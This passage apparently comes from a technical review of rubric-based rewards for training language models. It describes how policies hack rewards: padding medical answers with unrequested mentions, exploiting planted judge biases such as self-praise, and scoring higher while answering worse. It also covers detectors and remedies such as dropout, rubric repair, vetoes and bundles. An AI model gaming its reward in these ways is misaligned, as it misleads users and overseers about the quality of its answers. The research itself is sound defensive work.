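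The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general limits of rubric grading. Averaging several judges' scores may therefore help little.

The grading prompt required judges to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing, but their most common specific mistake was still overlooking one of several required parts, at 32.9% of cases. Splitting such criteria into separate items might help, although the researchers did not test this.

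### A signal for when to stop training

Because running three judges throughout training is expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They started from the fact that the model writes much better responses when it can read the rubric. With the medical rubrics in its prompt, the untrained model earned a panel score of 0.75, compared with 0.25 without them. Training with the weak judge never raised the score above 0.38 when the rubrics were not in the prompt.

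Their measure, the self-internalization gap, shows how close the policy has come to writing as if it could see the rubric. They sample responses y with the rubric in the prompt, then calculate how probable the same policy finds each response with and without it:

Δ = average of [log π(y | prompt) − log π(y | prompt and rubric)] / number of tokens in y

Δ is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write such responses without the rubric. A value of −0.3 means that removing the rubric makes tokens about 26% less probable on average (geometric mean).

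In all four runs, Δ rose and fell with the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's own score kept rising until the end of training, or nearly so, and therefore gave no indication of when to stop. In runs with the weak medical judge and three sizes of policy, stopping at the peak of Δ lost at most 0.13 percentage points of panel score, while choosing the checkpoint with the highest training score lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points.

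This signal can't reveal a gap in the rubric, because it uses responses written to satisfy the rubric as the ideal. In the medical run with the strong judge, Δ improved until the end, even though the trained policy's answers got worse in other ways.

### Higher scores for worse answers

To look for gaps in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three reference judges to compare the trained policy with the untrained model, both with and without the rubrics. In the medical run with the strong judge, the trained policy won on 85.8% of prompts when the reference judges used the rubrics, but without them the judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts.

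| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that rewarded a response for containing something, such as the name of a symptom or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Criteria that required the response to be correct or to avoid something carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of "contain this" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

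Longer answers contained more claims and therefore more false ones. Responses that met more of the "contain this" criteria tended to have more false claims in total, but the proportion was no higher. These are correlations, and nobody retrained the policy with a more balanced rubric to test the explanation. An imbalance is easy to create, though, because it is easier to list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it could mislead.

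The reversal also depends partly on how the researchers worded the comparison. Their instructions for judging without a rubric were to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it works against the kind of response that the rubrics encouraged. The reversal was much milder on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41.

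A stronger training judge reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

### Biases planted in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding one known bias to an ordinary judge:

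reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b

A second judge sets b to 1 if the response shows a chosen habit and to 0 if it doesn't. The four habits were using particular words, adding blessings or good wishes, praising the response itself, and following a rigid three-part format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each habit as the bias, on an instruction-following task and on health questions, for eight runs in total.

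The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the runs. The researchers dated the start of the gaming to the first step at which the biased reward had diverged from the ordinary score and the habit had become common among the highest-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

| Task | Rewarded habit | Odds ratio | Start of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
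| Health | Good wishes | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

The odds ratio compares how often the habit appears in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. If self-praise appears in one in five good responses and one in three bad ones, the odds are 1/4 and 1/2, and the ratio is 0.5. Habits with low ratios took longer to spread, probably because training for quality initially discouraged them. Six runs of one small model are weak evidence for a general rule. The two runs without gaming rewarded good wishes in the instruction task and the three-part format in health. Wang and colleagues suspect that both habits were too rare there for the policy to discover.

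After that, how quickly a habit spread depended on how easily the model could produce it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the three-part format in 66% of attempts and the other habits in at least 95%. That format also spread much more slowly, and raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made little difference to how fast it spread.

The gaming reduced real performance. The score on an instruction-following benchmark was 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias, and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bias. The corresponding HealthBench scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1.

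Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for signs of gaming without being told which bias they planted. Over the six runs, its estimates of the step at which gaming began were off by a combined 120 steps, compared with 198 to 420 for general-purpose coding agents. Simpler monitors, which examined checkpoints one at a time, missed three of the six cases. A response that ends with good wishes looks harmless by itself, and the problem shows only in a comparison of early and late responses.

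### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can exploit a shortcut more easily if the rubric rewards that shortcut at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore remove a random share of the criteria, typically 30% or 50%, each time they score a prompt. They always keep at least three criteria and use the weighted average of those that remain as the reward. They still use the full rubric for testing.

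All responses in a GRPO group must be scored on the same reduced rubric. Otherwise, two identical responses could get different rewards because one was scored on a criterion they both meet and the other on a criterion they both fail. When all responses share a rubric, dividing the reward by the total weight of the remaining criteria doesn't change the advantages, because GRPO's normalisation cancels it.

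Dropout does not change which responses have the higher reward on average. If each criterion has a probability f of being dropped, a response's lead over its group, before division by the standard deviation, has

average = (1 − f) × full lead, variance = f(1 − f) × Σ w²δ²

where δ is how far the response is above or below the group's average on a criterion. Suppose one response owes a lead of 4 to a single criterion, and another leads by 1 on each of four criteria. With f = 0.5, both lead by 2 on average. But the first response's lead is always either 4 or 0, while the second's is between 1 and 3 in seven cases out of eight. This extra noise may slow the learning of shortcuts that depend on one criterion, though the researchers offer this only as an intuition. A habit that satisfies many criteria at once, such as writing at greater length, should meet much less resistance.

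Rubrics often state the same requirement in several criteria, which weakens the method. One medical rubric, for a question about the age at which children get a common elbow injury, had three criteria about the upper age limit, including one that required a section titled "Upper Age Limit". If f is 0.5 and the method drops each criterion independently, it drops all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so it drops the whole requirement 50% of the time.

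The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger "gold" judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The table gives the average gold scores late in training, over steps 400 to 600, and the highest gold score the policy trained without dropout reached at any point.

| Model and field | Peak without dropout | Late, without dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
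|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. For the 8B model in science, the late score was 7 points higher with 50% dropout, but the policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In all six rows, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better policy than continuing with dropout. Developers need a trustworthy judge to find that peak, but occasional checks require far fewer calls to it than scoring every reward.

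The gains in medicine may be noise. The first 4B medical run with 50% dropout scored 26.2, but when the researchers repeated it, it scored 23.1, almost exactly the score without dropout. All but one of the other settings had a single run. The repeat also weakens the case for Block Dropout, which the researchers report as better in all six settings. In the 4B medical setting, Block Dropout scored 2.8 points higher than the repeat but lower than the first run.

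Dropout also suits only long rubrics, like the ones tested here, which averaged about 30 criteria. If a reward had only three criteria, such as correctness, brevity and a flawed bonus for negative answers, Rubric Dropout would change nothing, because it always keeps at least three. Without that minimum, it would sometimes drop correctness and reward only brevity and negative answers. Long rubrics can lose vital criteria too, as 50% dropout would leave the ambulance advice unrewarded about half the time. The researchers suggest exempting essential criteria but did not test this.

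### Repairing a rubric before training

Dropout leaves the rubric's gaps in place. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, instead look for gaps before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written by a language model and repeats two steps:

1. An attacker model writes a response that is meant to pass every criterion while seriously failing the task. The attack succeeds if a judge gives the response full marks and a separate quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms the flaw.
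2. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands if the flawed response no longer gets full marks and a reviewer model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

The process ends after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France required only that the answer be Paris. A response that placed Paris in Asia got full marks, so the repaired rubric included a check for that error.

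The researchers measured rubric quality by how often the rubrics gave the better of two responses the higher score, counting ties as half right. Averaged over nine test sets, accuracy was 70.1% for the original rubrics, 74.0% for the best earlier method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out flawed responses. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria.

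The researchers then trained three small models with these rubrics as rewards. RubricArmor came first on 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, though often narrowly. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, Qwen2.5-3B's length-corrected win rate rose from 15.6% before training to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. Qwen3-4B's rose from 40.0% to 42.4%, compared with 42.2% for the best earlier method.

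These results are only indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces gaming, as the researchers say, because they did not track a reference score alongside the reward during training. GPT-4.1-mini was the training judge and GPT-4.1 graded the final policies, so the two may share biases that the policies learned to exploit. One model also served as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so any flaw it can't detect would remain after every round.

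The method also doesn't prevent compensation, where passing some criteria makes up for failing others. It searches for bad responses that pass every criterion, but a policy also earns reward for passing most of them. If the repaired rubric has five equally weighted criteria, a response that fails one by placing Paris in Asia but meets the other four still earns 0.8.

### How far a stronger judge can stand in for true quality

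Many of these findings depend on a stronger model from another family to judge quality. Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether such judgments are reliable by comparing them with about 3,200 expert judgments in each field. They used macro-F1, which averages a grader's performance on passes and failures and is 100 when the grader agrees perfectly with the experts.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
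| Weak training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Strong training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The experts' judgments confirm that the weak judge was worse, but the panel agreed with the experts no more than the strong training judge did. Some of the 15% to 28% exploitation measured with the strong judge may therefore be the panel's own errors. Requiring the panel to be unanimous was not clearly better than using a single member, which suggests that the three models share errors, although experts also disagree with one another. The test used answers from older GPT-4 models, so it doesn't measure how well the panel judges responses from a policy trained to score well with a judge.

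Changes in a reference score are more informative than its level. As Yang, Guo and colleagues point out, a judge that scores every response two points too high can't make the reference score fall while the training reward rises. But a judge's bias may change with the text. If it penalizes long lists more than readers would, its scores will fall as the lists in responses get longer, even if readers are just as satisfied.

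A reference judge can also miss damage. The policy that Wang and colleagues trained to praise itself scored almost ten points lower on the instruction-following benchmark than the policy trained without the bias. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of responses, it scored higher, at 10.5 versus 8.5. The researchers suspect that the judging model favored the habits the policy had learned.

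The measured rate of exploitation also depends on how developers set up the reference judge. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests generated rubrics on tasks that have no supportable answer, to see whether an evasive or invented response can outscore an honest one. For one set of 45 rubrics, the measured rate was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7% depending on the judge's configuration, even though the responses and rubric scores were identical each time.

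Mahmoud and colleagues' panel likewise reversed its verdict when it no longer had the rubric. A reference judge that uses the training rubric can expose the training judge's errors, but it will reward the same omissions. To find those omissions, developers need assessments made without the rubric, preferably by experts who read responses from late in training.

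## Rules that stop criteria from offsetting one another

Even with a better rubric and a better judge, success on other criteria can make up for failing a vital one. Designers can prevent this by changing the aggregation rule, but each alternative has drawbacks, such as a weaker learning signal or a threshold that someone has to choose.

### The minimum and the product

The simplest alternative uses only the lowest score:

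R = min(r₁, …, r_K)

If the reward is the lowest of the criterion scores, a reply that scores 0.5 for both accuracy and clarity beats one that scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for clarity. With yes-or-no scores, the reward is 1 only if the reply meets every criterion. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) uses this form for role-playing chatbots, giving a reply 1 if its format, length and novelty are all acceptable and 0 otherwise.

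The minimum counts only the lowest score, so making the balanced reply more accurate does not raise its reward until it also becomes clearer. The rule also makes every criterion vital. In the chest pain rubric, a reply that gives the ambulance advice in an unkind tone would earn 0, the same as one that omits the advice. When Li and colleagues trained their 4B model on the minimum of correctness and brevity, a long correct solution also earned 0, and the policy ended up guessing in nine tokens, with a pass@4 of 0.219.

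Multiplying the scores is less drastic:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_K

The product also favours the balanced reply, by 0.25 to 0.18, and it rewards an improvement in any score as long as no other score is zero. But a high score can still partly offset a low one. Scores of 1.0 and 0.3 multiply to 0.30, which beats the 0.25 from two scores of 0.5. The product also shrinks as criteria are added, so ten scores of 0.8 give only 0.11. It fails with negative scores, which learned reward models often produce, because two scores of −2 multiply to a reward of 4.

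### Flattening the criteria already met

In 2024, before rubric rewards became common, researchers found a version of the product that suits learned reward models. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, choose a reference response for each criterion that is good enough, and compare every new response with it:

R = log σ(r₁ − r₁ʳᵉᶠ) + … + log σ(r_K − r_Kʳᵉᶠ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

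Under the Bradley–Terry model, each σ term is the probability that annotators prefer the new response to the reference on one criterion. R adds the logarithms of these probabilities, so it equals the logarithm of their product. If the judgments on different criteria are independent for a given response, that product is the probability that the response beats the reference on all of them.

In the paper's example, a balanced response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two criteria, while another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total. The new rule instead compares the products of these probabilities, which are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.45. With a KL multiplier of 1, this raises the balanced response's probability relative to the other's by a factor of 1.8.

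The logarithm also flattens the reward once a response is clearly good enough. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes a response about ten times as likely under the raw score, but only 1.01 times as likely under the new rule. The curve is nearly straight well below the reference, so improvements there keep their full value.

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless. They counted a response as a win if it scored above the starting model's median on both criteria. Training with the new rule produced wins more often than training with the best of nine weighted sums, at every distance from the starting model. However, the reward model used to judge wins was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones used in training, so it may share their biases.

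If the reference is too high, nearly all responses fall on the straight part of the curve and the rule becomes a plain sum. If it is too low, the reward flattens while the policy still has a lot to improve.

The rule has no effect on a rubric of yes-or-no items. Each transformed item still has only two possible values, so their total is another weighted sum. Some newer methods instead use the judge's probability of answering "yes". But Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that confident judges give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the score is again nearly pass-or-fail.

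### Constraints with learned multipliers

Designers can also set a required level for each criterion. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, write the problem as

maximise J₀(π) subject to Jᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ for every i

where Jᵢ is the policy's average score on criterion i, θᵢ is the required level and J₀ is the main objective. Training then maximises

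J₀ + μ₁(J₁ − θ₁) + … + μ_N(J_N − θ_N)

and adjusts the multipliers μᵢ as it goes. Suppose 95% of replies must contain the ambulance advice and only 80% do. With a step size of 2, the multiplier rises by 2 × 0.15 = 0.30 at the next update. Once 97% of replies contain the advice, it falls by 0.04 per update, so training spends less effort on a criterion that the policy already meets.

Moskovitz and colleagues wanted to stop a policy from pushing a reward past the point where real quality starts to decline. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations, with one score for similarity to a reference reply and another for matching its intent. When they maximised either score alone, quality on other measures rose and then fell. The best stopping point for the two scores together differed from the stopping points for each score alone, and finding the joint point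 required repeated checks against a trusted measure of quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a learned reward model and still needs a gold model to find the stopping point.

The multipliers have to keep adjusting, because with fixed multipliers the objective is just a weighted sum. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies models that receive corrected facts in their prompts, uses fixed multipliers and shows this equivalence.

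*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a problem whose best policy no weighted sum can produce and even the standard method of adjusting multipliers can miss. Suppose a robot must spend at least 40% of its time in each of two rooms. For almost any multipliers, the robot maximizes its reward by staying in one room. As the multipliers swing back and forth, the robot may meet both requirements on average over training, although no single version of its policy does. The paper's solution is to give the policy the current multipliers as an input and keep updating them while the robot acts.

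A constraint on an average also doesn't constrain each reply, so a policy can meet a 95% requirement while omitting the ambulance advice in one reply out of 20. The method did not prevent collapse when Li and colleagues adapted it to correctness and brevity, and the 4B model's pass@4 was 0.222.

### Strict priority

If nobody knows what level is achievable, designers can rank the criteria instead. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, start with the set Π₀ of all policies and narrow it one criterion at a time:

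Πᵢ = the policies in Πᵢ₋₁ whose average score on criterion i is within εᵢ of the best in Πᵢ₋₁

Suppose three policies give the ambulance advice in 99%, 98.5% and 90% of replies, and their average scores for everything else are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. With no tolerance on the first criterion, the rule selects the first policy regardless of its other scores. A tolerance of one percentage point selects the second, and a tolerance of ten points selects the third. With a small tolerance, the lower criteria hardly matter unless several policies are almost equally good on the higher ones.

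Skalse and colleagues prove that one family of their algorithms converges to the right policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions. Designers cannot know that difference in advance, and a language model will never try every possible text. The guarantee covers only the final policy, so the agent may behave unsafely while learning.

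Tercan and Prabhu describe the few earlier methods as heuristics that lack guarantees and sometimes fail to reach the goal (*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The convergence proofs are an exception, but they hold only under demanding conditions. For language models, researchers have since built priority into how single responses are scored, as in the gate by Li and colleagues.

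### Vetoes

A veto keeps the weighted sum but cancels it when a response fails an essential criterion:

R = m × (w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K), where m is 0 after an essential failure and 1 otherwise

If the ambulance advice is an essential criterion, the chest pain reply that omits it scores 0 instead of 0.75, even though it meets all nine minor criteria. The reply that includes the advice and meets five minor criteria still scores 0.67.

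Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use vetoes for questions about images. They set the reward to 0 if a response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or between 0.5 and 1 on two or more. They also veto responses with repetitive text or mixed languages. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, their method beat a reward based only on checking the answer by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. The method also changed the rubrics and how they were scored, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the veto. The reported scores for both rewards come from the checkpoint that did best on those same benchmarks.

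Before applying the veto, they stretch each criterion's scores within the group of responses to make small differences visible, which weakens the veto. Suppose every response scores between 0.1 and 0.3 on an essential criterion, and the threshold for the stretching is 0.5. The formula spreads these scores from 0 to 0.5, so the best of these failing responses now counts as partly meeting the criterion. That response escapes the veto if it has no other partly met essential criterion.

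Vetoes also make the judge's mistakes more damaging. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of met criteria, and its errors are independent, a response that meets all five essential criteria loses its whole reward about 23% of the time. Yu and colleagues reduce such errors by having a program check every criterion that has a definite answer.

### What a weighted sum did to medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) contains the most direct test of whether the aggregation rule harms open-ended answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions using GRPO, with a weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward. They then graded the policy on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on question-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency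 referral is clear.

Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy produced a 10,890-character answer that failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in too much text. Appropriateness also fell in the 8-billion-parameter model, from 62.5 to 29.5.

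DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigned both scores. It agrees with physicians almost as well as they agree with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced F1 score). When it compared answers without a rubric, it chose the untrained model's answer in 65.7% of the pairs with a clear winner. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another company, did so in 93.6%.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how much each edit changed the reward, which ranges from 0 to 100. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised the reward by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. Paraphrasing alone changed the reward by 1.1, so the effects of those two edits are within the noise. Adding relevant material that no criterion required raised the reward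 by 22.7 points.

They also tested other explanations for the collapse:

- **Length.** Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness was still only 27.1.
- **Judge.** GPT-5.6-luna ranked eleven models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A judge from the training judge's own family also found a decline, but of only 8.2 points.
- **KL penalty.** A multiplier of 0.04 brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage reached only 28.4, so the policy had learned little.
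- **Data.** Fine-tuning on the dataset's ready-made responses, each the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3.

The last result rules out the dataset's questions as the cause, but not its rubrics, because picking the best of six responses exploits a rubric's flaws much less than 300 steps of reinforcement learning does. Picking the best of six also gave higher appropriateness than any policy in the study trained by reinforcement learning.

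Changing the weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and penalised needless tests, but appropriateness was 25.3. This doesn't rule out that larger weights would help, because the other criteria could still outweigh the critical ones. Critical criteria made up 13.5% of the list, so if the original weights were similar, tripling them gave these criteria only about 38% of the total positive weight.

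### Bundles that must hold together

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five bundles that follow the stages of a medical consultation. A bundle counts only if the response meets every criterion in it. If qᵢ is 1 when the response complies with criterion i and 0 otherwise, the score of bundle k is

sₖ = the product of qᵢ over the criteria in bundle k

and the reward is

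R = (W₁s₁ + … + W_B s_B) / (W₁ + … + W_B)

where B is the number of bundles and Wₖ is the total weight of the criteria in bundle k, ignoring signs. If the policy meets each criterion independently with probability pᵢ, the benefit of raising one of those probabilities is

∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = (Wₖ / total weight) × the product of the other probabilities in the bundle

Suppose a bundle has 40% of the total weight and contains four equally weighted criteria. The policy gives the ambulance advice 10% of the time and meets each of the other three criteria 90% of the time. Under a weighted sum, the incentive to meet each criterion is 0.10. In the bundle, the incentive is 0.4 × 0.9³ = 0.29 for the ambulance advice and 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.03 for each of the others. The policy therefore gains the most reward by improving how often it gives the ambulance advice.

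A language model rewrites each bundle as a short paragraph, and the judge gives the whole paragraph one verdict. The paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the response fail the bundle whatever else it contains. In the edit test, the rewritten bundles cut the reward for naming an item from 7.3 to 2.2 points and deducted 5.8 points for a needless test.

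One training question came from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria were grouped into four bundles: recognising the emergency (weight 59), explaining possible causes (118), describing the tests (36) and communicating clearly (20). The bundle scores are still added together, so a response that fails to recognise the emergency but passes the other three bundles scores 174/233, or about 0.75. Bundling stops criteria from offsetting one another only within a bundle, so a vital bundle needs a veto to prevent the others from making up for its failure.

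| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria in bundles | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the original list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single bundle | 36.9 | 33.5 |

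ProRubric improved both appropriateness and coverage compared with the weighted sum, but its appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's. The two rubric-free judges disagreed about whether ProRubric's answers were better than the untrained model's. A mild KL penalty helped ProRubric much more than it helped the weighted sum. With a multiplier of 0.01, ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the sum.

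### How much of the damage comes from the sum

The best evidence against the weighted sum is that bundling the original criteria, with their wording unchanged, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. This recovered about a third of the 28.1-point loss. Each of the three runs with bundles beat all three runs with the sum.

Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar reversal to rubrics that leave out important faults, and an experiment in the appendix of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports that explanation. The researchers kept the weighted sum and added one criterion to every rubric, that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person. Appropriateness rose almost as much as with bundles, to 34.2. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1. The new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check, so it was likely to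 help on this test. Still, we would expect this result if the original rubrics had omitted something important.

Something other than compensation between bundles, the researchers' explanation, must cause most of ProRubric's remaining loss. The single-bundle version makes such compensation impossible, yet its appropriateness was 36.9, almost the same as with several bundles. The judge may be part of the cause. Before training, the judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on 27.5% of the physicians' criteria. After training with the weighted sum, it did so on 44% to 46%.

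Having a judge give the unchanged list one overall score also may not isolate the effect of stopping criteria from offsetting one another. In the edit test, this judge took off 4.5 points for a needless test, although no criterion forbade it, so the judge may also have been filling gaps in the rubric.

The benefit does not depend on a strict all-or-nothing rule, since partial credit for each bundle worked about as well. In science, changing only the aggregation recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost, while ProRubric's rewritten bundles recovered 7.5. The weighted sum and incomplete criteria therefore both contributed to the damage.

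### Why writing and dialogue fared better

The researchers repeated the training in three other fields. To compare fields, they scored appropriateness on four general criteria, including whether an answer avoids unnecessary material. The last two columns show how much two of the edits raised the weighted-sum reward before training.

| Field | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | Naming an item | Adding unrequested material |
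|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Empty mentions earned the most reward in medicine, where the decline was also largest. In dialogue and writing, mentions earned much less, so the policy gained less by filling its answers with them. Science criteria often required a derivation, which a mention doesn't provide, but the policy could still increase its reward by writing more.

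The edit test does not explain why writing improved, because unrequested material earned more there than in science, where appropriateness fell. The researchers suspected that writing policies worked new material into the text instead of adding it at the end, but its position made little difference in a follow-up test. The untrained model had its lowest appropriateness score in writing, 38.9, so it had more room to improve there, and users may have wanted fuller stories. The rubrics also differed, averaging 7.5 criteria in science and 27 to 32 in the other fields. Four fields are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric.

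Bundling can also lower scores when breadth is the goal. On ResearchQA, which rewards thorough coverage of scientific literature, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the weighted sum scored 62.9.

### The price of conjunction

Requiring a response to meet every criterion makes the reward sparse again, like a pass-or-fail reward. If a policy meets each of ten criteria 80% of the time, independently, it meets all ten only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time. At 50% each, it meets all ten in about one of every thousand responses. Real criteria often succeed or fail together, which makes joint success more common, but a policy still can't meet all the criteria more often than it meets the hardest one.

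The size of the bundles determines how much criteria can offset one another and how sparse the reward is. The table shows ten equally weighted, independent criteria split into bundles of equal size. The last two columns show how often eight responses to a prompt would all get the same reward, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from.

| Criteria per bundle | Highest reward without the vital criterion | No signal, criteria met 80% of the time | No signal, criteria met 50% of the time |
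|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.8 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 0 | 40% | 99% |

When all the criteria were in one bundle in the medical experiment, rewards were identical within 63% to 66% of the groups, which may explain why coverage was lower, at 33.5 instead of 35.0. Partial credit for each bundle can restore some of the signal, and it scored close to strict bundles in the same experiment.

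Turning a judge's graded scores into passes and failures also discards information. Fan and colleagues scored each criterion by how strongly a judge favoured "yes" over "no". With Mistral-7B as the judge, adding up the raw scores ranked 75.3% of the sets of candidate responses in exactly the right order. Converting the scores to pass or fail before adding them cut this to 31.4%, because it created many ties. Their method keeps the graded scores but limits how much any one criterion can add to the difference between two responses, so one extreme score can't outweigh several others. Criteria can still offset one another, because Fan and colleagues define the right order by how many criteria each response meets, regardless of their importance.

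## What kind of text the model settles on

An aggregation rule ranks the possible responses, but how often the trained policy writes each one also depends on how likely that response was before training and on the strength of the KL penalty. For a fixed reward, an exact formula gives the best possible policy, so we can work out when training should preserve or destroy variety.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

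Write π₀ for the starting policy, R(y) for the reward of response y, and β for the multiplier on the penalty. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where both sums cover every possible response to a prompt. Now multiply each starting probability by e^(R(y)/β), and divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to one:

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z

Solving this for R(y) and substituting it into the first equation gives

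J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another gives their odds:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × e^((R(a) − R(b))/β)

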